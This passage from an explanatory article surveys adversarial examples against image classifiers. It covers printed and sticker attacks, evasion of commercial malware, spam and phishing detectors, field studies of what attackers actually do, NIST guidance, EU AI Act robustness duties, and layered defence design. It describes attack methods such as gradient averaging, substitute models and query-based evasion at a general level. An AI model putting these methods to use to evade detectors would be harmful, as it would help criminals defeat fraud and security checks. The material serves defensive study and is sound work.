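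The budget here is four times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses to test ImageNet networks, and the gap may be smaller at 4/255. Even so, accuracy against perturbations made on ordinary networks can be a poor guide to robustness. Anyone who relies on adversarial training should also test with perturbations made on other adversarially trained networks, many of which are free to download.

### From printed pictures to commercial products

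Early attacks fed the altered pixel values straight into the network. For *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio instead printed altered pictures on an office printer and photographed them with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting. They had computed perturbations of at most 16/255 for Inception v3, a convolutional network. A large fraction of the photographed pictures still fooled the network, although the perturbations were computed without accounting for the camera.

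Those experiments gave the attacker full access to the network. The team also demonstrated an attack without that access, in which a printed picture of a washing machine fooled a phone app. Kurakin and colleagues mention less systematic tests in which fooling images still worked on convolutional networks after being photographed.

Later attacks were designed to work through a camera. An attacker can average the gradient over many simulated angles and lighting conditions, much as adaptive attacks average over a defence's random choices. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that made face-recognition systems miss or misidentify the wearer, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. These changes are visible, so they aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, but people may not recognise a sticker on a road sign as an attack.

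Researchers have also broken commercial products without access to their models' weights. Vassilev and colleagues list a modification that worked across many files against Cylance's malware detector, and an attack on Proofpoint's email filter by researchers who had trained a substitute for it. Neither product classifies photographs. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a test on production image-recognition systems in which Xiao and others targeted the step that resizes the picture. The resized picture showed something different from the original, so the system failed even though the model correctly labelled what it received.

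### What attackers do in practice

Most known criminal attempts to fool image classifiers use simpler methods than adversarial perturbations. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition step in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of someone else or used deepfakes, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. According to US prosecutors, one man got fake driving licences past the system by wearing wigs, as part of a fraud worth $2.5 million.

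Apruzzese and colleagues looked for gradient-based attacks in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real site to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to examine a screenshot of each page. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 screenshots as uncertain for the 40 most imitated sites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate evasion.

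None of the 100 pages clearly required the attacker to compute a gradient. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20), and some pages used more than one. Attackers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The researchers looked only at pages that had made the detector uncertain, so their sample excluded any page it had confidently accepted. They also picked out suspicious pages by eye, so they could have missed well-made adversarial perturbations, which are invisible. They acknowledge that nobody can prove how an attacker made an image without asking the attacker.

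Incident records have a similar gap. The AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A successful evasion may go unnoticed, and a company that notices one has little reason to publish the details. The ID.me figure has the opposite bias, since it counts attempts that the company found.

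In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that seven machine-learning detectors accepted them, while the pages still looked the same. Contestants had no access to the detectors' weights and could see only their scores. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages against all seven detectors. The winning team used only 320 queries, but it took 42 days and relied on expert knowledge of web pages. It had first planned to copy the detectors and attack the copies, but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries. The fourth team sent 9,982 queries, probably with an automated method that took little human effort. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

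The people who run such systems have mostly treated adversarial examples as a low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five studies from 2020 to 2022. In one, Grosse and others asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?" Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that computing an adversarial example is easy compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious trace, and that criminals already have other methods that work.

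That argument depends on what attacks cost, which can change. Coding agents can already break some published defences without human help, and they could also make the engineering cheaper. Attackers may turn to gradient-based attacks once the simple tricks stop working.

Until recently, research did little to settle the matter. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues collected from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% used image data but only 20% experimented on real systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics attacked a real product, but it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

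Later papers disagree about how much it matters that attackers lack access to gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against intrusion detectors, because outsiders have neither the weights nor a way to send queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which used gradients, points out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best ones. This is less efficient than using gradients, but it may be enough for an attacker who can test many candidates.

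### What NIST and the EU AI Act say

NIST's voluntary guidance, published in March 2025, describes adversarial examples as widespread across many kinds of model. Like the experiments that compare architectures, it does not support the idea that convolution is the root of the problem. It names three classes of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check a network's output over a whole range of inputs. All three reduce accuracy or require more computation, and Vassilev and colleagues call resisting evasion while staying accurate an open problem.

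They are more pessimistic about defences in general, whose design they call "inherently ad hoc and fallible". They overstate slightly when they say that Tramèr proved detection equivalent to robust classification. His theorem does not account for computing time, so a practical detector could still be easier to build than a robust classifier.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, a category that includes many uses in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under Article 15(5), according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, these systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change their use, outputs or performance. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among the attacks providers should guard against. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in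 the instructions for use.

These duties are not binding yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, the National Law Review reports. The deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. For some systems used by public authorities and some components of large EU databases, the deadline is in 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

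Bastounis and colleagues object to such rules. They argue that general, unquantified demands for reliability "must acknowledge the existence of inevitability results", theorems showing that some accurate classifiers are bound to be fragile. A provider can't meet a demand for complete resilience if no accurate classifier has it, and the Act doesn't specify a perturbation budget or success rate that would make the demand more precise.

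The final text partly resolves this. Bastounis and colleagues quote one sentence from the version the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. In the final Act, the next sentence requires technical solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and Lewis Silkin reads this as an element of proportionality. On that reading, a provider has to take reasonable measures but not impossible ones. In addition, the theorems concern classifiers, while the duty applies to whole systems, which can include a person who checks doubtful cases.

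Proportionality doesn't supply the missing numbers, though. Technical standards could supply them by setting tests that a provider can pass, but the standards are late, which is one reason for the delay. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* also calls for further guidance to keep the Act's proportional safeguards effective as the technology changes.

### Designing for a classifier that can fail

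If nobody can guarantee a classifier without adversarial examples, a designer first has to decide which attackers matter. Calling a product "robust" means little without stating what the attacker knows, how many queries they can send, how they can change the input and what a successful attack is worth. A model inside a phone app needs to be tested against attackers with full access to it. Transfer attacks are a more realistic threat to a server that returns only a delayed decision, but a test with full access still shows what would happen if the weights leaked.

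The tests should include adaptive attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it. They add that testing can make an attack take more effort than many attackers will put in, but can't give a guarantee, so organisations may also need other measures. The most important of these is to limit the harm one wrong label can cause.

Facebook's system against spam and banned content, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, works this way. A post has to get through four layers:

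1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, and blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time.
2. The access layer checks whether the user got the account or permission legitimately.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour typical of spammers, such as acting unusually fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, with classifiers for nudity or hate speech, for example.

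The image classifier is therefore the last layer of defence. A separate step then decides whether to remove the post, ban the user, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. Someone whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, so they learn little that would help with the next attempt. The layers also share information. If an account looks suspicious, but not enough to block, the system can limit how often it posts.

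None of this makes the classifier harder to fool. Someone with a genuine account could compute a perturbation on a substitute network, post the picture once and get it past all four layers. But to spread it widely, the attacker would need many accounts or many posts, which the first three layers are meant to catch. The description comes partly from a Facebook employee and gives no figures for how often the layers succeed. The design also suits spam better than a face-recognition lock, where a single mistake may be enough to let an attacker in.
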